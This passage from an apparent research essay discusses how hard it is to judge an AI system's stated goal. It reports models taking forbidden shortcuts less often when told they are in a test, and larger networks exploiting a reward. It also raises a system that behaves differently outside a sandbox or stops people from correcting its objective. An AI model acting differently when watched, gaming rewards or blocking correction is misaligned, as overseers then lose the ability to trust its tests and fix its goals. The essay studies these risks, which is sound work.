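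Another possibility is that models behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, whereas the same line hardly affected the previous version (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but Anthropic's own tests also suggest that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this awareness to have influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not say how large the influence was, or whether it made the behaviour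 better or worse.

### What makes a stated goal harder to judge

Readers of stated goals have some advantages over designers, but they also face difficulties that most designers did not, including vagueness. Booth and colleagues could compute exactly what each four-number reward function favoured, but nobody can do this for "help people to flourish", so a reader can't correct a mistake about it by calculation.

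The system that pursues the goal may also be far more capable than anything in the record. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, larger networks exploited a reward under which smaller ones had behaved sensibly. A system's sensible behavior is therefore limited evidence of how a more capable successor would pursue the same goal.

Developers can test the system in a sandbox or give it responsibilities in stages, but neither method shows how it would behave with much more power than the trial allowed. A system that recognises the sandbox may also behave differently outside it. Ofria could try three versions of his rule because his organisms couldn't stop him from changing it. A system with enough control over its surroundings could stop people from correcting its objective after the first mistake.

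The cost of error also changes how much evidence a reader needs. If an approved goal brings a benefit $G$ when it is safe and a loss $L$ when it is not, approval is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ that the goal is unsafe satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

A reader can accept any $p$ below 50% when the loss equals the gain, but $p$ has to be below 1% when the loss is 99 times the gain. Even the lowest estimate from the audit of agent tasks was 16%. The audit's figures come from different objectives, and many of the flaws were trivial, so they do not estimate $p$ for a stated goal. But they give no reason to expect that reading alone could bring $p$ below 1%.

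### Reading one goal closely

If an AI system truthfully said, "I want the people I talk with to understand things better," most readers would probably picture a patient teacher with good examples and approve. Someone at OpenAI who read the instruction to be playful and nerdy could just as easily have pictured a witty mentor, but the reward for that personality turned out to favour mentions of goblins.

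A more careful reader would foresee the general kind of failure, which is that the system will explain too much. A user who needs a payroll program repaired by noon may get a lesson on date formats. It is much harder to predict the particular habit the system will develop. It could end every answer with a quiz, or leave its answers incomplete so that users have to work out the rest. The wording of the goal gives no reason to expect one habit over the other.

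The stated goal also leaves open how to add up understanding across people. Suppose ten people ask for help, and eight gain 5 points of understanding each while two gain nothing. The total is 40 and the average is 4. Turning the last two away leaves the total at 40 but raises the average to 5. A system that aims to raise the average has a reason to refuse slow learners, while one that aims to raise the total does not, even though both could truthfully state their goal in the same words.

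The reader can ask an AI about its stated goal, which no designer could do with a fitness function. A truthful system that cares about the average would admit that it might turn people away, and the reader could then withdraw their approval. Questions about quizzes, incomplete answers and people who never wanted a lesson would help in the same way. Being able to ask is probably the greatest advantage that stated goals have over written objectives.

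But the reader has to think of the question first, and the system has to be able to answer it correctly. A system can be entirely truthful about its goal and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation or to describe its own habits. Nothing suggests, for example, that OpenAI's model could have told anyone about the goblins beforehand.
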